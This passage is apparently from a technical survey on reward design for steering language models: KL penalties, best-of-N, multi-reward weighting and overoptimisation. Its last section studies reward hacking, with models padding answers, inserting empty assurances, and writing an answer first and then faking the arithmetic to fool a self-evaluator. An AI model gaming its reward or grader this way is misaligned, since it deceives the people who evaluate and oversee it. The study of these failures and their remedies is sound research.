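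$$r(x)=\begin{cases}s(x,a)&\text{if }-4\le\bar\ell(x)\le-2\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is now 0.80 for A, 0.30 for C, and 0 for B and D. The limits, like the typical value in the previous section, can come from human writing.

The band still relies on an average. If two thirds of a text repeated praise at −1 per token and the rest was jumbled text at −7, the mean would be −3, the same as A's. With an attribute score of 0.99, this text would score highest. A hard limit also gives no guidance when every text in a batch falls outside the band, because they all score zero. A penalty that grows with the distance from the band would avoid this.

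*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses a hard limit when choosing how strongly to alter a model's internal activations. Invalid output, such as text that runs to the maximum length without ending, scores minus infinity. For valid output, the score increases with steering strength but is discounted as the model's predictions move away from the base model's.

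The best evidence for conditional rewards comes from mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier to learn than correctness, and the model learned it first. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose to 57.7%, from 53.1% with the ordinary sum of the two rewards, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. If praise words are easier to produce than good prose, the equivalent for steering is to reward positivity only when the writing is acceptable.

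### Adding likelihood or subtracting a KL penalty

Adding the base model's log-likelihood to the reward and subtracting a KL penalty look similar, but they have different optima. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model, $\pi$ for the steered model and $\beta$ for the weight. Adding the log-likelihood gives the objective

$$J_1(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\big[r(x)+\beta\log\pi_0(x)\big]$$

The value in brackets is fixed for each text, and the average of these values cannot exceed the largest one. The best policy therefore always writes the highest-scoring text, unless several texts tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective does not reward variety.

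The KL penalty subtracts $\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$ from the average reward. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$J_2(\pi)=J_1(\pi)+\beta H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_x\pi(x)\log\pi(x)$$

The only difference is the entropy $H(\pi)$, which rewards variety. To find the optimum, put the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J_2(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

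Then define a distribution proportional to the denominator, with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Substituting it gives

$$J_2(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same algebra, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising under a constraint.

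For any two texts $x$ and $y$, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of $x$ over $y$ by $e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The difference of 0.5 between A and C multiplies them by about 148.

The penalty can keep the model producing good writing more often than repetition, which adding likelihood to the reward cannot do. Each repetitive text like B may be more probable than any single text like A, but there are vastly more texts like A. Suppose the base model writes the four kinds of text in the proportions below, and the reward is the attribute score alone.

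| Kind of text | Base model | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like A | 20% | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| Like B | 0.1% | 3.2% | 98.5% |
| Like C | 79.9% | 2.5% | about 0 |
| Like D | one in a billion | about 0 | about 0 |

With the weaker penalty, B's 0.19 higher attribute score outweighs its rarity. The two kinds are equally common when $\beta$ is about 0.036. B and D have the same attribute score, so their ratio doesn't change with $\beta$.

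The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is $\log p(a\mid x)$ and $\beta$ is 1, the optimum is $\pi_0(x)\,p(a\mid x)$ up to a constant, which is the Bayes' rule formula from the first section. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the classifier's probability to the tenth power. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) writes the penalty coefficient as $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when the penalty coefficient is zero, the objective no longer includes the base model.

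Using both a likelihood reward and a KL penalty counts likelihood twice. If the reward includes $w\log\pi_0(x)$ for the whole text, where $\pi_0$ is the base model, and the KL penalty has coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy contains the factor $\pi_0(x)^{1+w/\beta}$. When $w=\beta$, this squares the base probabilities and shifts the output towards the most predictable texts. For a 20-token text, averaging the log-probability over the tokens reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.05.

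### Several attributes at once

Each additional attribute adds a score, often on a different scale. When scores are summed, each one's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies between texts. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) therefore divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training data. It then doubles the weight of the topic reward because topic matters most for the task.

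*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) studies how to combine several style classifiers when training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. Its candidate rewards include softmax probabilities, binary labels, calibrated scores and a sum whose weights change from text to text. Softmax scores can give training a poor start if the base model almost never writes text that satisfies two classifiers together, because there are then few good examples to reinforce. The changing weights are meant to decide which classifier takes priority when that is unclear.

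Normalising the combined reward can also discard information. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, generates several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two outputs are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. Liu and colleagues show that total scores of 0 and 1 produce the same training signals, −0.71 and 0.71, as totals of 0 and 2. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, so passing both tests gives a signal twice as strong as passing one. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO.

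When nearly every output scores close to the maximum on one reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalising that reward separately enlarges them because it divides by their small standard deviation. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The paper compares this with fixed weights and with gradient-based weights, which take more computation. The table shows accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark.

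| Weights | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, GDPO | 3B, GRPO | 3B, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32.55% | 33.82% | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Gradient-based | 33.41% | 33.93% | 35.60% | 36.43% |
| SAW | 33.53% | 34.02% | 36.35% | 36.62% |

SAW came first every time, but its lead over fixed weights was only 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. It is also awkward to use with likelihood because the mean log-probability is negative. A developer would first have to shift the scores above zero, and the size of the shift would affect the weight.

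No weighting scheme removes a real conflict between attributes, such as asking for a text that is both sad and funny. *C3TG* (2025) sets a target for each classifier score instead of maximising it. The method rewrites a text repeatedly to reduce

$$E(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\lvert C_i(x)-T_i\rvert+\sum_j\gamma_j\,\lvert C_j(x)-C_j(x_{\text{prev}})\rvert$$

where $C_i(x)$ is a classifier score, $T_i$ is its target and $x_{\text{prev}}$ is the text before the rewrite. The second sum penalises changes in attributes that the rewrite should leave alone. With a target of 0.8 for positivity, A would incur no penalty in the first sum, while B and D would each incur 0.19. A jumble with fewer praise words could still hit the target, so this does not replace a fluency score.

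Settings that work for one attribute may fail when combined with settings for another. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) steered nine models towards a language and a behaviour at once by altering their internal activations, without training on a reward. They scored the results with a harmonic mean of language and behaviour scores, and in most cases also included relevance to the question. Fixed steering strengths tuned separately for each attribute averaged 49.6 out of 100, and strengths that adapted to the context but were trained separately averaged 64.8. Training the adaptive strengths together raised the average to 82.5, compared with 72.4 for prompting alone.

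## How is the reward applied, and how hard can it be pushed?

A developer can use the score to train the model, to choose among finished texts, or to adjust token probabilities while the model writes. The last use requires scoring unfinished text. Most zero-shot classifiers were trained on complete passages, so they are unreliable on a fragment such as "The film was not", which could still become praise or criticism.

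### Policy-gradient training

PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm from the first section, gets only one score for each finished text, with no indication of which tokens raised or lowered it. It therefore trains a second network, called the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the prediction was 0.5 and the finished review scored 0.8, the advantage is 0.3, and the update makes the token more probable.

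For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch, and the clip function keeps the ratio $\rho_t$ within a narrow range. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising its probability above 0.12 does not improve the objective further until the model generates a new batch. Clipping limits the change in each round of training but not the total change, since four rounds of 20% increases roughly double the probability.

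GRPO, the group-relative algorithm from the previous section, needs no value network because it compares each text's reward with those of other texts written for the same prompt. Every token in a text gets the same signal. With either algorithm, the classifier only has to score finished texts.

### Training on sorted samples

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) replaces policy gradients with ordinary next-token training. The method repeats three steps. First, the model writes texts and a scorer rates them. Second, the software sorts all the texts collected so far into equal-sized groups by score and adds a marker to each prompt showing the text's group. Third, the model trains on every group, with a penalty for departing from the base model. To get high-scoring text, the developer puts the top group's marker before the prompt.

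In a sentiment experiment with five groups, the researchers used prompts for which none of GPT-2 Large's continuations were positive. After training, 47% were positive with Quark and 43% with PPO. Perplexity rose from 11.4 for the base model to 14.5 with Quark and 15.2 with PPO. The classifier that supplied the reward also measured the result, so the human ratings are more informative. Raters found Quark's text more positive than PPO's in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%.

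Including low-scoring texts in training helped keep the output fluent and varied. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to avoid toxicity using only the highest-scoring group of texts, the average toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations was 0.115, compared with 0.194 when they used all the groups. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model had overfitted to a small set of high-scoring texts.

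### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling generates N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training, but it uses more compute at generation time because it has to generate and score N texts for each one it returns. Only the order of the scores matters, so using a probability or its log-odds as the reward gives the same result.

### Changing token probabilities during decoding

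Reward-augmented decoding, the 2023 method of Deng and Raffel, intervenes at every token. It takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text so far and scores the results. It then adds each score $r$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the token's logit $z$:

$$p(x_t)\propto e^{z(x_t)+\lambda r(x_{\le t})}$$

Suppose, as in the first section, that "wooden" has a probability of 0.05 after "The acting was" and "superb" has 0.03. If the text with "wooden" scores 0.2, the text with "superb" scores 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 5, the odds of "superb" over "wooden" rise from 0.6 to about 12, a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

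This method needs a scorer that can judge unfinished text. Deng and Raffel trained GPT-2 Small to predict the label of a whole comment or review from every prefix of it, giving longer prefixes more weight. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can reuse its work on earlier tokens and process only the new one. Decoding took 3.4 times as much computation as usual with GPT-2 Large as the generator, but only 3% more with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is far larger than the scorer. For sentiment, the method performed comparably to PPO and Quark, even though both had been trained with the classifier used for the evaluation.

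A developer with only a zero-shot classifier has no labelled texts for training such a scorer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, found a way around this with a method called CriticControl. GPT-2 first writes complete continuations, and an entailment model, BART-Large-MNLI, scores how well each one fits a topic. A small network called the critic learns to predict that final score from the text so far, much like PPO's value network, while GPT-2 itself stays unchanged. During generation, the critic's prediction $V$ adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens:

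$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=\frac{V(x_{\le t})}{V(x_{<t})}\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

A token that raises the predicted score from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes 1.5 times as probable. The formula is Bayes' rule when $V$ is exactly the probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

Human raters judged 89% of the texts to be on topic, or 73% when the critic had not been trained on the topic. In direct comparisons with FUDGE, an earlier decoding method, they found CriticControl's text more relevant 53% of the time and less relevant 32% of the time. Its perplexity was also lower, 17 compared with 69. However, Kim and colleagues always chose the most probable token after the adjustment, which lowers perplexity by itself.

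| Method | Changes the model? | What the classifier scores | Extra work for each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Yes | Finished texts | None after training |
| Quark | Yes | Finished texts | None after training |
| Best-of-N | No | Finished texts | N − 1 further texts, N scores |
| Reward-augmented decoding | No | Unfinished texts | $k$ scores per token |
| CriticControl | No | Finished texts, to train a critic | Critic's predictions at each token |

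### How far each method moves the model

The KL divergence from the base model gives a common measure of how far steering has changed the output. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-N there is a simple formula. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank $u$ by score, while the best of N has the density $Nu^{N-1}$, the weighting used earlier for its average true reward. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

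$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This formula gives 0.6 nats for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Many papers treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. If a model can write only two texts, each half the time, best-of-N can at most choose the better one every time, so the divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include the same text twice, as is usual for longer texts.

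Best-of-N can make a text at most N times as probable as under the base model. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so the changes compound. Suppose the base model gives a text a probability of $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion. A trained model could write that text every time, for a divergence of 30 nats. By the formula above, best-of-N would need about 29 trillion samples to reach the same divergence.

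Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty. They also warn against using divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize against a scorer. Training can increase the divergence without affecting the reward, so reinforcement learning uses many more nats than best-of-N for a similar gain.

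### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is optimising a proxy so far that the true reward falls. To measure it without paying for many human ratings, Gao and colleagues used the score from a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to instructions. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

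The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, but in both, $\gamma$ determines how quickly the gains erode. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at $d=\alpha/(2\gamma)$ for best-of-N and $d=e^{\alpha/\gamma-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

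With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the peak for best-of-N is at 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.4 moves it to 1.6 nats, or N = 12. An N that worked with one classifier may therefore be far too high for another.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\gamma$, so they could be optimised further. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger, six-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. When compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal divergence, the curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

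Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to texts unlike any the proxy had trained on. Simple random error cannot explain the fall, because it makes the gold score lag behind the proxy, as in the winner's curse, but still lets it rise. Their set-up leaves out the error between the gold model and human judgement, which the gold model only approximates.

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality.

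Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the proxy's training data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit. If $p$ is 0.01, 3,000 comparisons support about 4.1 nats and 300,000 support 8.7. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 45%.

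The experiments used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score as the data grew, plain logarithmic growth explained 99.0%, and growth with the square root of $M$ explained 80.3%. The evidence is therefore much stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. A zero-shot classifier has no preference dataset to put into the formula, so the developer has to find the peak by testing.

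### Does a KL penalty help?

The argument for a penalty is that it keeps the output close to the base model's text, where classifiers are more reliable. In the film-review experiment of Ramamurthy and colleagues, described in the first section, the penalty prevented about three quarters of the rise in perplexity but also more than two thirds of the gain in positivity. Stopping the unpenalised run early might have had much the same effect.

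Gao and colleagues tested this possibility by varying the penalty coefficient. The gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached. A larger coefficient made the gold score level off sooner, with the same effect as stopping early. At a given divergence, it raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also already includes an implicit penalty for moving away from recent versions of the model, which may have had some of the same effect as the explicit penalty.

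*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trains a model on number puzzles. It reports that when the model was trained against a learned reward, a strong penalty held back learning, while a weak one let performance fall. With no penalty, performance improved for 2,500 steps and then dropped below its starting level. The paper suggests restricting the model to tokens that the reference model considers likely. Ramamurthy and colleagues had tried a similar restriction based on a recent copy of the trained model. When they combined this restriction with a KL penalty, it balanced reward and perplexity better than PPO.

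How the penalty is calculated also matters. Lu and colleagues computed it over the whole vocabulary at each token, which lowered Quark's perplexity from 13.3 to 12.7 with almost no change in toxicity. When they estimated it from the sampled token alone, perplexity rose to 13.9.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically when a penalty can fail. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If both parts are independent and light-tailed (extreme values are exponentially rare), and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme values are more common, and some policies have an enormous proxy reward even though they barely diverge from the base model and have no more true reward than it does.

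Such a policy almost always writes normally but very occasionally produces a text with a huge reward error. Suppose the base model gives this text a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the steered model writes it once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence is about 0.001 × log(0.001/$e^{-100}$), or 0.09 nats. If the text has a reward of 10,000, the average reward rises by 10, so the divergence penalty hardly matters.

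Real reward models may not make errors this large. Kwa and colleagues tested two and found that the scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Generating the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

An attribute probability, unlike log-odds, cannot exceed 1, which rules out this failure. In the example above, the text could add at most 0.001 to the average. The cap has to apply to each text, because if only the average reward is capped, a policy with very little divergence and no real improvement can be close to optimal.

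A capped reward can still lead to ordinary overoptimisation. In the previous section's example, repetitive praise won under a weak penalty although its score was only 0.99. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true quality in practice, so their favourable result for light-tailed errors may not apply.

### Overoptimisation at inference time

Best-of-N can also go too far, although it never changes the model. Suppose that a text's true reward equals its rank by proxy score, except that the top 1% of texts exploit the classifier and are worth nothing. The average true reward of the selected text is then

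$$V(N)=\int_0^{0.99}u\,Nu^{N-1}\,du=\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.99^{N+1}$$

| N | Divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 0.08 |

The proxy score rises throughout. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that as N grows, the true reward either moves in only one direction or reverses exactly once. It can therefore rise and then fall, as here, but it cannot recover afterwards. If it falls from the start, the best choice is N = 1.

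They recommend soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N texts at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. With $\lambda=0$ every text has an equal chance, and with a very large $\lambda$ it becomes ordinary best-of-N. In one test, they made the proxy and true scores conflict only in the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen $\lambda$ produced around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Choosing $\lambda$ required true scores for a sample of texts.

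*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical value. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell. The paper's alternative uses a stricter penalty than KL divergence to limit how much selection can raise the probability of any one text. Its performance does not decline as N grows.

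*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Sriraman and Block measured success by how often the chosen text beats one from the base model, which is closer to how people evaluate open-ended writing. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the proxy usually ranks pairs of ordinary texts correctly. They also note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated method in the earlier experiments. Too large an N still does harm, and they propose another variant that provably avoids this harm.

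Finding a good N is fairly easy once people or a trusted judge have rated a pool of texts. Those ratings are enough to estimate the average true reward at every N up to the size of the pool, whereas testing a new penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning requires another training run.

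## What do models write when they exploit the reward, and which remedies have held?

Models that exploit a reward write whatever the scorer overrates, such as needless ellipses, two-word summaries or stories that all end at a wedding. Pang and colleagues trace these errors to three causes: wrong labels in the scorer's training data, features that happened to accompany good text there, and kinds of text missing from the data. A fourth cause arises with written criteria, which can omit something readers care about. No remedy has removed the problem. The remedies with the best evidence are stopping training early, labelling the model's current output and continuing to train on good examples. Averaging several judges failed in a direct test.

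### Wrong labels

In the Sudoku experiment from the first section, wrong labels on 0.05% of the classifier's training examples ruined the generator. If a test set contained the same share of such grids, misjudging all of them would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so a developer would be unlikely to notice.

The errors did so much damage because they were consistent. All the mislabelled grids ended in 7, so the classifier learned that pattern and the generator copied it. The same number of random errors would have been much harder to exploit. Pang and colleagues give the example of careless annotators who mark every long paragraph as effective negotiation, which would teach a generator to write long paragraphs.

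A zero-shot classifier can inherit consistent mistakes from the data for its original task, which the developer using it may never have seen.

### Accidental correlations

A scorer can also learn a misleading pattern from correct labels. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward for each token. The rewards came from a classifier that predicted whether a token was free of error. It was trained on existing translations, in each of which experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors. Because ellipses were error-free 98.3% of the time, the classifier gave them rewards close to 1. A translation's reward was the sum of its tokens' rewards, so adding an ellipsis raised it by almost a point.

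By the end of training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, despite a KL penalty. BLEU never exceeded 21.0 in any run, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning.

In another run the model overused "conduct", a rare word that was error-free about 95% of the time. It turned a sentence about countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission into a claim that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run it favoured "in accordance with". The researchers suspect that banning such words would lead the model to others, perhaps less obvious ones.

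In the best-known case from sentiment steering, researchers at OpenAI reportedly optimised a GPT model too far, by accident, against a reward for positive sentiment. The model's continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the opening. The stories usually reached the wedding by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This account comes from an online post about other people's work, so its details are less certain than those of a published experiment.

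A commenter on the post suggested that the reward came from a weak sentiment predictor, which was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The reward also did not measure how well the ending suited the opening, so the same ending scored highest for every story. A reward for answering a user's request, by contrast, favours different texts for different requests.

A small difference in the classifier's confidence could have this effect. Suppose a classifier gives wedding endings a 0.999 probability of being positive and other happy endings 0.98, though readers might find both equally happy. If the reward is the log-odds, weddings score 3.0 higher. At the optimum under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, the ratio of weddings to other happy endings is then about 20 times what it was in the base model. With a coefficient of 0.5, it is about 400 times. If the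 reward is the probability itself, the ratio rises by only 2% and 4% at those two coefficients.

Similar habits appear with much larger models and scorers. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. One of their three rewards came from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences between pieces of writing. The writing model sometimes opened with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well. It also inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that added nothing to the meaning, because the reward model scored text containing them slightly higher.

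Despite these habits, human annotators tended to prefer LongWriter-Zero's texts to those of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. A model can therefore exploit its reward and still improve, which makes the exploitation easier to miss than a collapse.

### Text unlike the training data

In a third version of the Sudoku task, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier only on grids ending in 1. It accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. After reinforcement learning, the average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the generator's grids were valid. The training labels were all correct and did not favour other endings, but they left the classifier's behaviour on those grids undefined.

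A summary generator also exploited its reward. Its task was to summarise a group of news articles using only claims that every article supported. The reward came from a classifier that judged, with 79% accuracy, whether an article supported a summary. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had two tokens or fewer.

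Such a summary is technically faithful because it contains almost no claims that could be wrong. A reward for positivity has a similar shortcut. The single word "Wonderful" entails "this review is positive" at least as clearly as a full review does, and nothing in an entailment model's training on ordinary sentences would lead it to score the word lower for being short.

A scorer's training data may also contain few long texts. The metric BLEURT was trained on about 247,000 translations rated by experts, of which only 58 had more than 40% repeated three-token sequences and only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. When Pang and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward for German-to-English translation, the average test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5. But on source sentences of more than 180 tokens, the translations became more repetitive as the score rose. For these sentences, highly repetitive translations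 averaged 42.7 and those with little repetition averaged 42.3, so the reward did not penalize repetition. Increasing the KL penalty did not solve the problem.

LongWriter-Zero was trained with a penalty for repetition, based on overlapping sentences and phrases. The model sometimes reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes, which the penalty was less likely to detect. Wu and colleagues added a check for repeated patterns as well as repeated wording. They say that this and other checks substantially reduced the most common forms of exploitation without eliminating them, but give no figures. They trained without a KL penalty, so the results do not show whether one would have helped.

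### Criteria that leave something out

Even a scorer that applies its criteria correctly can reward bad text if the criteria are incomplete. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write biology abstracts with eight specified attributes, such as research area, organism and data type. A larger language model identified each abstract's attributes, and the reward was the share that matched the request.

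One output that scored 8 out of 8 was a single sentence about whether "larval synaptic plasticity is preserved" in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. It names the organism, and the larger model inferred the research area, the cellular scale and the experimental method from a few technical terms. The request also required the abstract to mention no particular disease, which is easy to satisfy in one sentence. None of the eight criteria required a full abstract, although real abstracts in the dataset average around 300 tokens. Training included a KL penalty with an initial coefficient of 0.2.

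Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished incomplete criteria from errors in applying them. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and during training a language model checked whether an answer met each criterion. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric.

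When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the more accurate checker over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

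The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be padded, off the point or subtly wrong. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test rebalancing the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the criteria before training.

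A reward for a single attribute is even less complete than these rubrics. For example, a reward based on the question "Is this movie review positive?" does not measure the other qualities that make a review worth reading.

### Training on "Is the answer correct?"

The clearest recent example of exploitation comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), whose method, RLME, is closely related to ZYN. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each solution, an evaluator received the problem, the solution, the final answer extracted from it and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes". With several evaluators and questions, the reward is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the evaluators give to the desired answers.

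The main experiment used one question, and the model being trained was its own evaluator. Although it had no access to the correct answers, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Across six trials, the improvement closely matched that of a model rewarded for matching the true answer. A model can apparently judge many solutions that it does not yet reliably produce.

The researchers then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. They contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question states.

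In one example, a customer who has ordered food wants to know how much more to spend to reach the $18 minimum for free delivery. The items cost $15 in total, so the answer is $3. The model wrote "Answer: 12" before doing any arithmetic, then gave the total as $18 and ended with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The solution is laid out like careful reasoning, with numbered steps and a restatement of the problem, but the working serves only to reach the answer the model had already written.

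Using a different evaluator did not reliably help. When a fixed outside model replaced self-evaluation, accuracy peaked and then began to decline with two of the models tested, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. Fixing the evaluator at the starting version of Qwen3 gave about the same accuracy as letting it change during training.

Showing the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when the evaluator saw answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%. The generator never saw these answers, so it could not tell on which problems a wrong solution would be caught.

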